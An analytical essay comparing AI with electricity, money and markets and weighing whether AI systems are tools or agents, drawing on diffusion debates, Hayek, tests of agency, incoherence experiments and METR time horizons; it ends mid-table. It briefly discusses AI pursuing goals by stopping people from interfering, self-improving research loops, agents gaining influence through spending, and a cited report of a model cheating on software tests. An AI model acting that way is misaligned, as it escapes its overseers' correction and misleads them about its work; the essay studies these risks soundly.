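Their main example is medicine. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one survey 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Each doctor could type in a treatment plan and ask what was missing, without a medical director having to approve a purchase or arrange training. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Alexander and his colleagues think AI can spread like this because it is so general, and in some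 ways so similar to a person, that a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by distinguishing adoption from intensity of use. A doctor who asks ChatGPT one question a month and a doctor who checks every treatment plan both count towards the 76 percent. The AI Futures Project put ChatGPT's traffic at a few hundred million conversations a day in 2025, which shows enormous reach but not how much work has changed. Alexander and his colleagues reply that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session.

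Both points are fair, and they matter for different questions. National productivity depends on what millions of ordinary workers do, so the hours and the reorganisation matter. For power, a few organisations could matter more than the average firm. Alexander and his colleagues name AI companies, governments and armed forces as the most important adopters in their forecast. Any of the three could change rapidly even if the national average changed slowly.

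They also dispute the lesson from self-driving cars. Because teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, they see the two-decade delay as a sign that current AI learns inefficiently from data, which could change. That is a reasonable objection to treating the delay as a fixed limit, but a system would still need testing before it carries passengers.

### Where AI differs from electricity

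An important difference is that AI is less reliable than electricity. A factory owner who buys a kilowatt-hour knows what it will do, and the next one will do the same. Developers also charge for AI by measured use, but two answers that cost the same can differ greatly in value, and one may be wrong. *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird*, a 2025 article in Prospect, makes a similar objection to the comparison, describing AI as far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

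This slows AI down because checking takes time. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to write an order for cardboard boxes, and a chatbot can draft one in seconds. If the clerk takes four minutes to check each draft and has to rewrite one in ten from scratch, the firm saves an average of five minutes per order rather than ten. It can save the other five by letting a buying agent place orders unchecked, but then it pays for the errors.

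Electricity also needed time to become dependable. Until 1885, most motors had less than one horsepower, and sparks from early motors were a fire hazard in lint-filled textile mills. David dates the main technical parts of a universal supply system to around 1902 or 1903, about twenty years after Edison's first station. AI may become more reliable too, but a wrong answer to an open question is harder to detect than a wrong voltage.

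The second difference is that AI needs less new infrastructure to reach its users, so it can spread faster. Electricity needed generators, cables and motors before anyone could use it. In 1899 factories ran more than 60 percent of their motor capacity on power they generated themselves, and according to Atack and Bateman, motors running on purchased power overtook those running on self-generated power only between 1914 and 1919. AI reaches most offices over internet connections that already exist. Its developers have to build data centres, but customers can switch to a better model without waiting for a new cable.

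This removes only one of the delays that factories faced. The motor in the mill at Taftville was also easy to fit because it turned the existing shafts, but for the same reason it changed little about how the mill worked. AI that fits easily into an existing office may have the same weakness. A law firm can have a chatbot summarise documents today, but it will gain less from this than from rethinking which documents it needs to produce.

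### AI's part in AI research

The third difference, which could have the largest consequences, is that AI can help develop its successors. A dynamo could power a workshop, but engineers had to design the next one themselves. AI models now write code, run experiments and analyse results for the companies that develop them.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development its Claude models do. The company estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic assessed its own work and used its own models to rate it, so the figure needs outside confirmation.

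Even if the figure is right, it doesn't translate directly into speed. Suppose it were a share of working time, Claude did its part instantly, and the remaining 74 percent took as long as before. Research would then go at most about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). That limit rises steeply with the share, reaching ten times at 90 percent, so if the index is accurate, its growth over six months matters more than its current level.

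Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. A loop sustains itself only if each improvement in the models speeds up research enough for the next one to come at least as quickly, even as the easier ideas run out. AI can speed up research considerably without meeting that condition.

The two sides disagree less about the automation of AI research than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually larger role in the research. Alexander and his colleagues also expect no sudden jump, but they think that a smooth curve can become very steep, and that AI systems will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. They argue that delays in diffusion matter little inside AI companies, because these companies face few regulations and their staff are skilled at using AI.

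Narayanan and Kapoor reply that benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment, so faster progress in methods has a limited effect until other organisations use the results. That holds for most economic effects, because a laboratory discovery doesn't make a hospital reorganise any sooner. The argument is weaker for risk, because an AI company is already deploying its models when it uses them itself, before selling them.

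### Which parts concern speed and which concern agency

The comparison with electricity is almost entirely about how fast a technology spreads, which doesn't show whether the technology is an agent. Factories were slow to adopt electric motors because of old buildings, expensive power and cheap labour, and none of these depended on whether a motor had aims. Domesticated animals took thousands of years to spread across the world, even though some of them, such as sheepdogs, are agents. A calculator app can reach millions of phones in a day without being one.

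Unreliable output isn't evidence of agency either, because dice are unpredictable too. The test for agency is whether a system adapts when circumstances change. A motor doesn't adapt when its belt snaps; it just keeps spinning. Using AI in AI research also mainly affects how fast the technology develops, rather than showing agency, since a model can write the code for its successor simply because an engineer asked for it.

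But agency could affect how quickly firms reorganise around AI. Owners and engineers took decades to redesign factories around electric motors. An AI agent could do some of the equivalent work itself, such as mapping a firm's procedures, rewriting its software and training its staff. Alexander and his colleagues even expect superintelligent systems to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. If AI agents did much of the reorganising, the forty years that electricity took would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

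## How far does the comparison with money and markets hold?

A banknote has value only while other people accept it, whereas a dynamo produces current whatever people believe. Comparing AI to money or markets is therefore mainly a claim about how people coordinate, rather than about how fast a technology spreads. Money is what people pay with, a price is the amount they pay for something, and a market is the arrangement in which they settle on prices, so AI could resemble one of these without resembling the others.

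### What money is

Textbooks usually define money by three functions: people accept it in payment (a medium of exchange), state prices in it (a unit of account), and keep it to spend later (a store of value). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* (2018) describes two competing theories of what performs these functions. In the commodity theory, money is a good, such as grain, cattle or silver, that people take in trade because they can easily pass it on. In the credit theory, a coin or note is only a token of a promise, and it works as money if the promise is credible and transferable. The credit theory fits modern money better, because the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971 and commercial banks now create most money by making loans.

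In *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, the economist Narayana Kocherlakota (1998) objects that the three functions describe money without explaining why anyone needs it. People can store wealth in other goods, and they could state prices in apples. He considers money as much a technological innovation as the steam engine, but since it is useless in itself, he asks what purpose it serves.

In his example, John has apples and wants bananas, while Paul wants apples but has no bananas to offer. With money, Paul pays John for the apples, and John uses the payment to buy bananas from George. Without money, the fruit can still change hands if everyone can see a complete record of past exchanges. John gives Paul the apples as a gift, and George sees this in the record and gives John bananas. If John had kept his apples, George would have seen that too and given him nothing. The gifts leave everyone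 with the same fruit as the purchases did, so the money served only to show George that John had given Paul the apples.

Kocherlakota extends this to any economy with money. Instead of using cash, people keep an imaginary balance for each person, which rises when that person gives something and falls when they receive something. Nobody gains a new way to enforce promises, so the record alone replaces the money. In three standard models of money, he found that money was a perfect substitute for the record in two but a very limited one in the third.

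A banknote records much less than a full history. George can see that John can pay, but not whether he sold apples, borrowed the money or stole it. This loss of detail can be useful. Kocherlakota notes that an insurer who knew all of a customer's past medical purchases might infer an inherited heart condition and refuse cover, whereas the customer's cash reveals almost nothing. Camargo (2009) adds that money can do better than a record that leaves out people's opportunities to trade. Such a record might show that John gave nothing last week, but not whether he refused Paul or never met him.

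Kocherlakota explains what money does, and the philosopher John Searle explains why a piece of paper can do it. In *Status functions and institutional facts* (2015), Searle contrasts a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, with a twenty-dollar bill, which buys things only because people collectively accept that it has the status of money. That status gives the bill's owner rights and other people duties. Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks argue instead that money needs no declaration of its status, and that people keep using it because it solves a problem for them. On either account, money stops working for its owner if everyone else stops treating it as money.

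In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), the German sociologist Georg Simmel called money the purest example of a tool, "a pure instrument". A hammer's shape suits it to nails, but money has no particular use of its own, and its owner can use it for almost any purpose. *Money as Medium and Tool* (Coeckelbergh, 2015) applies Simmel's ideas to modern financial technology and stresses that money is also a medium between people and a social institution. Money still fits the ordinary definition of a tool better than a chatbot does, since even a chatbot that only drafts letters chooses the words.

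### How a price coordinates strangers

Most of the published comparison between AI and the economy concerns prices rather than money, and it goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single person has. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities won't last. Statistics can't convey such facts to a central office, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do.

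In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a new use for it has appeared somewhere in the world or a source of it has disappeared. People who use tin start to economise, and some switch to substitutes. That makes the substitutes scarcer, so people who use those economise too, and most of the people involved never learn what happened to the tin.

Suppose three firms together use 100 tonnes of tin a year, and a mine closes, leaving 80 tonnes. Each firm has a maximum price it would pay per kilogram. If the firms compete for the tin on price, the one with the lowest maximum, here a can maker, gives it up first. An official who allocates the tin knowing only the total might instead cut every firm's supply by a fifth.

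| Firm | Tin used before | Highest price per kg | Value lost if the price decides | Value lost if everyone is cut by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solder maker | 40 tonnes | $50 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Bronze foundry | 40 tonnes | $35 | $0 | $280,000 |
| Can maker | 20 tonnes | $28 | $560,000 | $112,000 |
| Total | 100 tonnes | | $560,000 | $792,000 |

Once the price passes $28, the can maker switches to aluminium and the other two firms keep using tin. To do equally well, the official would have to know what tin is worth to each firm, which the firms may never have told anyone. Hayek compared people in a market to an engineer who watches a few dials instead of the whole machine.

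Prices leave out a great deal. A buyer who sees tin at $30 can't tell from the price whether a mine closed or a factory opened. Farrell and colleagues call prices lossy because of this missing detail. They add that market prices may not reflect the harm from carbon emissions unless a government builds it in, for instance through a carbon tax. Official statistics have similar gaps. Before 2008, central banks followed a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability behind the financial crisis was building up.

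### A language model as a summary

Farrell and colleagues group election results, national statistics and AI models with prices. In their example for language models, a person asks a chatbot for help with a job application letter. The model's training data includes some of the letters that thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Training adjusted the model until it was good at predicting which words tend to follow which, so it responds with text that would be likely to follow such a request. The applicant benefits from what the earlier writers knew without meeting any of them, much as the can maker benefits from what other people know about tin.

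Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains part of how the detail disappears. To respond to a new request, a model has to treat different-looking passages as similar. It therefore loses distinctions that made no difference in training, including some that matter to a particular user. The detail can sometimes be recovered. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi note that a researcher with access to both the model and its training texts can trace an answer back to individual sources. Nobody can do the same from a price alone, although someone with records of every trade could get closer.

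Shalizi also retells a story from early AI that supports the comparison. In January 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted to try out a program that proved theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. They wrote the program's rules on index cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one part of the program when another part called for it, and together they proved the theorems. Simon, who was a political scientist as well as a computer scientist, saw markets, bureaucracies and computer programs as ways of processing more information than one person can handle. The experiment illustrates that idea, but a program with explicit rules works very differently from a modern language model.

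Farrell and Shalizi stress that developers train statistical models to do well on average. Suppose 99 percent of the requests to a model are common and 1 percent are unusual. The model answers 5 percent of the common requests and 20 percent of the unusual ones incorrectly. A change in training then cuts errors on common requests to 4 percent but triples errors on unusual ones to 60 percent. The overall error rate falls from 5.15 to 4.56 percent, so the developer may count the change as an improvement. But people with unusual requests are worse off, and they may get no warning that the answers have become less reliable.

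Summaries can therefore create winners and losers, as Farrell and Shalizi show with the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could order it without inspecting it. Owners of grain elevators profited at the farmers' expense by mixing grades. To use invented figures, suppose top-grade wheat had to be at least 90 percent sound and sold for $1.00 a bushel, while the next grade sold for 80 cents. An owner could buy one bushel that was 96 percent sound and one that was 84 percent sound for a total of $1.80, mix them to reach 90 percent, and sell the two bushels for $2.00. The farmers suspected they were losing money but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect some people to have the same trouble describing how AI has harmed them.

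### Where the parallel stops

A price changes with each new trade, whereas a large language model can be months out of date. Training the leading models is so expensive that developers do it only at long intervals, as Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge. If a tin mine closes tonight, a model that finished training last year has no information about the closure. The model may be able to look up tomorrow's tin price with a search tool, but it would then be using the market's summary instead of its own.

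A price also gives people a reason to act on it. When tin becomes more expensive, a can maker who ignores the change pays more for every kilogram, whereas someone who ignores a chatbot's advice to use less tin pays nothing extra unless the advice was right for some other reason. Market prices coordinate people partly because everyone in the market faces roughly the same price. Two firms that ask the same chatbot about tin can get different advice because they worded the question differently, a problem Farrell and Shalizi raise for officials who consult a language model about government policy.

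No single company sets the price of tin unless it has cornered the market, but a language model's developer can shape its answers. The developer chooses the training texts, pays people to rate answers and can add hidden instructions. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Farrell and colleagues worry that concentrated ownership could let the owners of large models take the gains at the expense of the people whose writing they use.

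In this respect, a language model is closer to the central office that Hayek distrusted than to the market he admired, because its developer gathers everyone's knowledge in one place. But it has an advantage over that office because it can work with text, which keeps details that statistics drop. Farrell and Shalizi suggest that a model could combine paperwork from a field office in Nebraska with data from Florida and national figures from Washington, which they call potentially extraordinary. Some knowledge may never be written down, though, such as the fact that a steamer is leaving half empty today. Even with written knowledge, a model that summarises public comments for a government may group the common complaints well but miss the one that reports a new problem.

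Prices and AI models both summarise information, but they differ most in what can happen next. A person or firm has to act on the price of tin, whereas a model's output can specify an order that a harness, the software around the model, then places. Farrell and colleagues deny that such models are agents, and Shalizi says that they lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has them. Those claims are about models, though, not the systems built around them. If a purchasing system also picks suppliers and pays them, the comparison with prices covers only the part that summarises information.

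### A rival to electricity

Writers who compare AI to markets and those who compare it to electricity both reject the idea that AI is a self-willed agent, but they disagree about what kind of technology it is. Farrell and colleagues accept that steam and electricity changed culture, but they don't count either as a social technology, because neither organises what people know. A motor drives a loom the same way whatever the weaver believes, whereas a language model works on what people have written.

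Farrell explains the difference in *Understanding AI as a social technology*. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's effects on society. He also gives a more political explanation of why technologies spread slowly. Putting them to use requires deep social changes, and people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit. Factory owners' decisions about when to replace old buildings, which were important to the spread of electricity, are only part of that explanation.

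Comparing AI to electricity leads to different research than comparing it to bureaucracy. A researcher using the electricity comparison would ask how long a hospital needs to reorganise around AI, and whether it then treats more patients. With the bureaucracy comparison, the researcher would ask which facts about a patient the model's summary leaves out, and whether a doctor or an insurer gains from that. Either approach could miss what the other finds. For example, a hospital could treat more patients while its software made consistent errors about those with rare diseases.

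Farrell and colleagues' comparison is stronger on content, because an AI model does summarise what people have written and electricity does nothing similar. It is less useful on speed. They don't try to forecast how quickly AI will spread, and the history of prices or bureaucracies wouldn't give them a figure like electricity's forty years. They also describe AI as similar to past "general purpose technologies" in its effects on productivity, so their view doesn't conflict with the economists' classification. Their view gives no reason to expect little harm, since they hold that markets and bureaucracies can ruin people without having intentions.

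### Whether AI could be a currency

None of these writers argues at length that AI resembles currency itself, and the resemblance is weak. A box supplier accepts $500 from anyone because the bank and other firms will accept it too. The supplier might trade boxes for a chatbot's marketing text, but only if it wanted the text, which is the limitation of barter that money removes.

AI models also differ from money in how they can be shared and copied. When Paul pays John, he no longer has the money, but a developer that sends a customer an answer still has the model and can send the same answer to a million others. A copied model also works as well as the original because, like Searle's knife, it works through its structure. A copied banknote is a forgery, and a copy of the file that holds a bank balance can't be spent, since the bank honours only its own records.

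Computing power, or the tokens in which developers charge for AI, could in principle become a currency, since some early societies paid with grain and cattle. The money would then be a claim on AI services rather than the AI itself. But computing time is a poor store of value because unused hours can't be saved. Tokens are also an awkward unit of account because one from a small model isn't worth the same as one from a large model.

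Prepaid credit with one developer looks more like the scrip that some nineteenth-century firms paid their workers, which only the firms' own stores accepted. The economist Jean-Pierre Landau uses that example in a commentary in the Taipei Times to show how restricted money can limit people's freedom. AI credit would become money only if people who didn't want computing accepted it because they expected others to do the same. For now, people buy computing power with money. The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete* lists it among the scarce goods that money prices will continue to allocate.

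Even if AI did become a currency, that wouldn't show that it lacked aims, any more than it did for cattle.

AI could do the job of money without being money. Landau imagines a future in which machines carry out all economic activity, debit and credit one another's accounts and never default, and he suggests that money might then have no role. This is close to Kocherlakota's economy with a perfect record. If AI systems kept a complete and trusted history of who had done what for whom, George could consult it and give John his bananas. Like anyone who keeps a ledger, those systems could change the entries, which would give them a power that coins don't have.

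The Daily Economy replies that scarcity will remain no matter how much AI there is. Land in central Tokyo and a skilled surgeon's attention will stay limited, and without money people would have to share them out through queues, quotas or official decisions. That is a strong argument for prices, and Hayek would have agreed. He thought that even a single mind with complete information would have to give each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance. But a planning system could use such numbers internally without letting anyone hold money. Landau is mainly worried about people losing the ability to hold money. Cash lets them decide what to buy, when and from whom, which an allocation doesn't.

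Landau also proposes that if AI had taken over, the best sign would be that money no longer mattered. That might be sufficient evidence, but waiting for it would be a mistake, because AI systems could gain a great deal of influence through ordinary spending.

### Being money and holding it

Money gives power to whoever can spend it. In the box-buying firm, the clerk used to decide which supplier got the order. If an AI agent now makes that decision and pays from the firm's account, it has replaced the clerk, and the money's role hasn't changed. An AI agent with an account is therefore much more like a holder of money than like money itself.

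The resemblance is only partial, because holding money involves both a right and an ability. In Searle's terms, the right depends on a status that people recognise. The firm owns the balance and has delegated control over some of the spending to the agent. Like the clerk, the agent has no claim of its own to the money. But the ability to spend can exist without the right. A thief can buy lunch with a stolen twenty-dollar bill if the café doesn't know it was stolen. Similarly, a supplier that receives a valid payment may ship the boxes without knowing whether a clerk, an authorised agent or an intruder sent it.

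Money gives an AI agent power only if the agent can spend it. An agent can't do physical work itself, but with a working account it can pay people to make boxes, load a lorry and drive it across the country. Like anyone who holds money, it depends on other people to honour the payment, and a bank can end its ability to spend by freezing the account. The bank can't take away the agent's ability to write code in the same way, because that ability doesn't depend on anyone else recognising it.

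The firm set the goal and the budget, so the agent is partly carrying out the firm's choice, but it also makes the choices the budget leaves open, as a human buyer does. When a supplier cancels, the money stays in the account until someone or something picks another supplier, and in this firm the AI agent does that.

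## Are AI systems agents or tools?

The buying agent picks suppliers and pays them, but it could still be a tool of the firm. In an interview on *The Daily Show*, Harari said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" and called it the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan quotes the interview and replies that AI is a tool. Part of their disagreement is over the word "agent", which Margaryan defines much more strictly.

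### The case that AI is a tool

Farrell and colleagues argue that large models are not agents, based on what the models compute. A model learns from human writing which words are likely to come next. Given the words "The supplier has cancelled the", it might assign 70 percent to "order" and 20 percent to "delivery". The software then picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, and repeats the process to produce a letter. People and animals, by contrast, act on a changing world, update their understanding of it with new evidence, and form new goals. Farrell and colleagues say that models invent facts because they have no conception of truth, and that making them larger won't turn them into agents.

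They also explain why so many people think otherwise. Large systems are hard to think about, so people turn them into characters. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi add that people have long treated bureaucracies, nations and markets as single minds with kind or hostile intentions. For example, a newspaper may report that the markets are nervous when only the traders are.

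This habit would make a fluent chatbot seem like an agent whether or not it was one, so it can't settle the question. The account of what models compute is stronger evidence, but it fits the early part of training best. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models don't pursue objectives until developers train them to. Developers do this with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding a model when its code passes a test. After this training, a model still picks one word at a time, but it has been rewarded for what its words achieved.

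Margaryan's argument is partly about what people should do. She objects to presenting AI as a competitor because this takes agency away from people and gives it to machines or, as the philosopher Thomas Fuchs argues, to those who design and control them. She also objects to calling AI a collaborator, since collaborators need a similar capacity for responsibility. In her view, AI should be a tool firmly under human control. That is a reason to build AI systems as tools, but it doesn't show that a particular system is one, and she wouldn't need to recommend it if AI could only be a tool.

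### Why developers turn tools into agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers could build "tool AI", which would work out the best option and leave the action to a person, as a route planner does when it shows a driver the quickest road. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users would prefer systems that act, because they are more useful. In the box-buying firm, the drafting chatbot only saves the clerk some typing. If the firm kept it, its costs would be higher than those of a competitor whose buying agent did the whole task, unless the agent made expensive mistakes.

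The alignment researcher Seth Herd accepts this argument in *AGI isn’t just a technology* and adds that systems that set their own subgoals are better at solving problems, because they can work backwards from the result. To have boxes on Friday, the buying agent has to order by Wednesday, so it has to find a supplier on Tuesday.

Herd also thinks that calling AI "a technology" hides the main disagreement, which is whether AI will have "full agency". He accepts the label, but only in the way that humans are technically animals. By "full agency" he means pursuing goals and choosing subgoals, which could include stopping people from interfering. A boiler can explode and kill people, but it doesn't look for a way around its safety valve. Herd says he would be far less worried about AI if he thought it would never have full agency, so he and the sceptics could at least agree that this is the question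 to argue about.

One reader of Herd's post objected that language models showed surprisingly little agency for their intelligence. They respond to a request and then stop, which the reader said alignment theorists had never predicted. Another reader answered that someone had connected an OpenAI model to a command line within weeks of gaining access to it in June 2020, and had tried to make it run by itself. Both descriptions are accurate, since the model does nothing between requests, but people keep building programs that send it requests in a loop.

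Events since then have mostly supported Branwen's prediction about what users would want, since many large firms are expanding their use of AI agents. But people still use AI as a tool, even where they have the best access to agents. METR, a research group that tests AI models, studied work inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that research there advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

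### Tests of agency

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agent products, notes that there is no widely accepted definition of an AI agent. Several tests for whether a system is an agent are still precise enough to use.

Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, something counts as an agent when it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to reach a goal. An observer can apply this to the buying agent by assuming that it aims for full shelves at low cost, working out what a sensible buyer would order tonight, and comparing that with the actual order. The observer doesn't need to know anything about the software. However, an object can easily pass this test by accident, since someone who assumed that a rock wanted to block a pipe would predict the rock's behaviour perfectly.

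*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes Dennett's idea a matter of degree by measuring how accurately an assumed goal predicts what a system does. Suppose the buying agent chooses among four equally likely suppliers, so a random guess is right 25 percent of the time. Assuming that the agent wants the lowest price explains very little if it predicts only 30 percent of the agent's choices, but if it predicts 90 percent, that is good evidence that the agent pursues low prices.

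Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four features that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it. The firm asks for a stocked warehouse and doesn't name a supplier.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions take effect without a person in between, as when a payment goes out overnight.
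- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time. A buyer might order extra boxes in November because suppliers close in December.

The list is useful for comparing systems. A spreadsheet rule that orders 500 boxes whenever stock runs low has a direct impact, but someone specified its every step. The drafting chatbot needs few instructions, although its draft has no effect until the clerk sends the order. Directness fits awkwardly on the list, though, because it depends on the access people grant, so it is closer to power than to agency.

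The causal test from *Discovering Agents* leaves access out and looks only at whether a system would adapt. In the mouse example, the experimenter moved the cheese and watched whether the mouse changed direction. The full procedure has another stage, which Kenton and colleagues use to separate what an agent wants from what it uses to get there. Simplified, it runs as follows:

1. Choose an action and an outcome that the system might be aiming for.
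2. Change how the action affects the outcome, and let the system learn about the change.
3. Check whether the system now chooses its actions differently.
4. To find out whether something is only a means, cut its link to the outcome, change it again, and check whether the system still responds.

The mouse takes account of the ice because slipping can keep it from getting the cheese. If its position no longer affected whether it got any cheese, it would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice. Researchers could run the same check on a buying agent that keeps asking for a larger budget. If it stops asking once extra money can no longer buy boxes, it sought the money only to buy boxes.

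### Five systems and the causal test

If someone disconnects a power line from a hospital and connects it to an empty building, current flows to the empty building, and no part of the wiring looks for another way to light the hospital. The amount of current may change, but it still follows the same physical law. The engineers in the control room would adapt, so the answer changes if we count them as part of the grid.

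When tin is scarce, its market price rises and buyers use less. Suppose a government starts refunding every price increase, so that a higher price no longer makes anyone economise. The price keeps rising as buyers bid for what is left, but it can't switch to another way of reducing tin use. The buyers and sellers do adapt, but each is trying to make a profit. Treating the whole market as one agent would attribute to it a goal, balancing supply and demand, that none of them needs to have.

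A **thermostat** responds to its surroundings, so it is easier to mistake for an agent. But it responds to the temperature, not to changes in the effects of its own actions, as the rewired heater example showed.

A chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose it writes long cover letters because the people who rated its answers during training preferred them. Employers then start throwing away letters of more than 200 words. The chatbot keeps writing long letters because its settings no longer change and nobody has told it about the new limit. The developer could retrain it, and the training process would adapt. But if an applicant mentioned the limit, the chatbot would probably write a shorter letter without being retrained.

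It isn't obvious whether that last response counts as adapting. The model is applying the same fixed rule to a different input, and Kenton and colleagues generally don't count systems with frozen settings as agents. But they also note that it is easy to tell a human in words that something has changed, and a language model can take in the same words. A person who hears about the limit also uses the same brain to act on it. The chatbot therefore seems to adapt within a conversation, though only to what its user tells it.

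An **AI agent** can find out for itself that its circumstances have changed. In the test where the supplier takes payment but stops sending boxes, the agent can see from the stock figures that nothing has arrived. If it then orders from another supplier, it has adapted without retraining. One such switch isn't enough to show agency, because a programmer could have written a rule to try the next supplier after a failed delivery. Handling a change that nobody had planned for, such as a supplier that ships only if the order includes a form in Portuguese, would be better evidence. The more changes of this sort an agent can handle, the more agency it has.

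| System | Does the finished system adapt? | Does it adapt if its makers or training count? |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | No | Yes, engineers would rebuild it |
| Market price | No | Traders adapt, but for their own ends |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, designers would change it |
| Chatbot | Within a conversation, if someone tells it | Yes, through retraining |
| AI agent | Yes, if it can see the results and switches | Yes |

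Kenton and colleagues emphasize that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But if that process always counts, almost every manufactured object is part of an agent, since a toolmaker would also change a hammer if nails became softer. In a dispute about power, the finished system matters more than the process that created it, because a developer may take months to retrain a model, and an agent with a payment account can spend a lot of money in that time.

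*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also criticises the causal test because it gives only a yes-or-no answer, and because that answer can change with the variables the researcher includes, even when the situation is the same. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on that choice. This makes the test less objective than it looks, but people disagree about these five systems mostly because they draw the boundary in different places, and they can state where they drew it.

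### Whether AI errors look like the pursuit of a goal

Hägele and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence that AI systems are less steady in pursuit of goals than people fear. They wanted to know whether models fail by consistently aiming at the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a firm needs 500 boxes every night, and three buying agents make different mistakes:

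| Agent's orders | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 600 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 or 600, equally often | 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 500 or 700, equally often | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |

The agent that always orders 600 behaves as if it had the wrong target, while the orders of the one that alternates between 400 and 600 average out to the right target but keep missing it individually.

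Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, although about as accurate, so the pattern was not only due to harder questions taking longer.

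As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions but tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

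Averaging several answers reduced the variance, which roughly halved each time the number of answers doubled. A student could ask a chatbot the same question 32 times and combine the answers, but a firm can't have its agent make a payment 32 times and average the results. Hägele and colleagues expect other error-correction methods to help too.

From this, they predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That is a reason to doubt some of the more dramatic forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence that AI systems aren't agents, because incoherence is measured as a share of a system's errors, not of everything it does. An agent that ordered correctly on 99 nights out of 100 and made a random mistake on the other would score 1 for incoherence if its mistakes cancelled out. It would still be pursuing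 a goal, just as the mouse on the ice is still trying to reach the cheese even though it ends up on the wrong side a quarter of the time.

The experiments also used 2025 models and tasks with clear targets. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, consistent error could become the main kind of error as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more reliably.

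### How long a task an AI agent can finish

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how much AI agents can do without help. To calculate one, METR measures how long skilled professionals take to complete software tasks. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the professionals took. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

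Suppose an agent's odds of success halve whenever the task takes a person twice as long. If its 50 percent horizon is four hours, its odds are 1 to 1 on a four-hour task, 2 to 1 on a two-hour task and 4 to 1 on a one-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80 percent chance, so its 80 percent horizon is one hour. A firm that needed high reliability could give this agent only much shorter tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can act autonomously. An agent may finish a task several times faster than a person. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because they can be done separately. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each repair reveals another fault. The agent has to respond to the results of its last step, so success on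 long tasks is indirect evidence of agency as well as skill.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though in March it corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. The table combines figures from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) with later ones from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The dates are release dates, except for the last two, which are when METR published its results.

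| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
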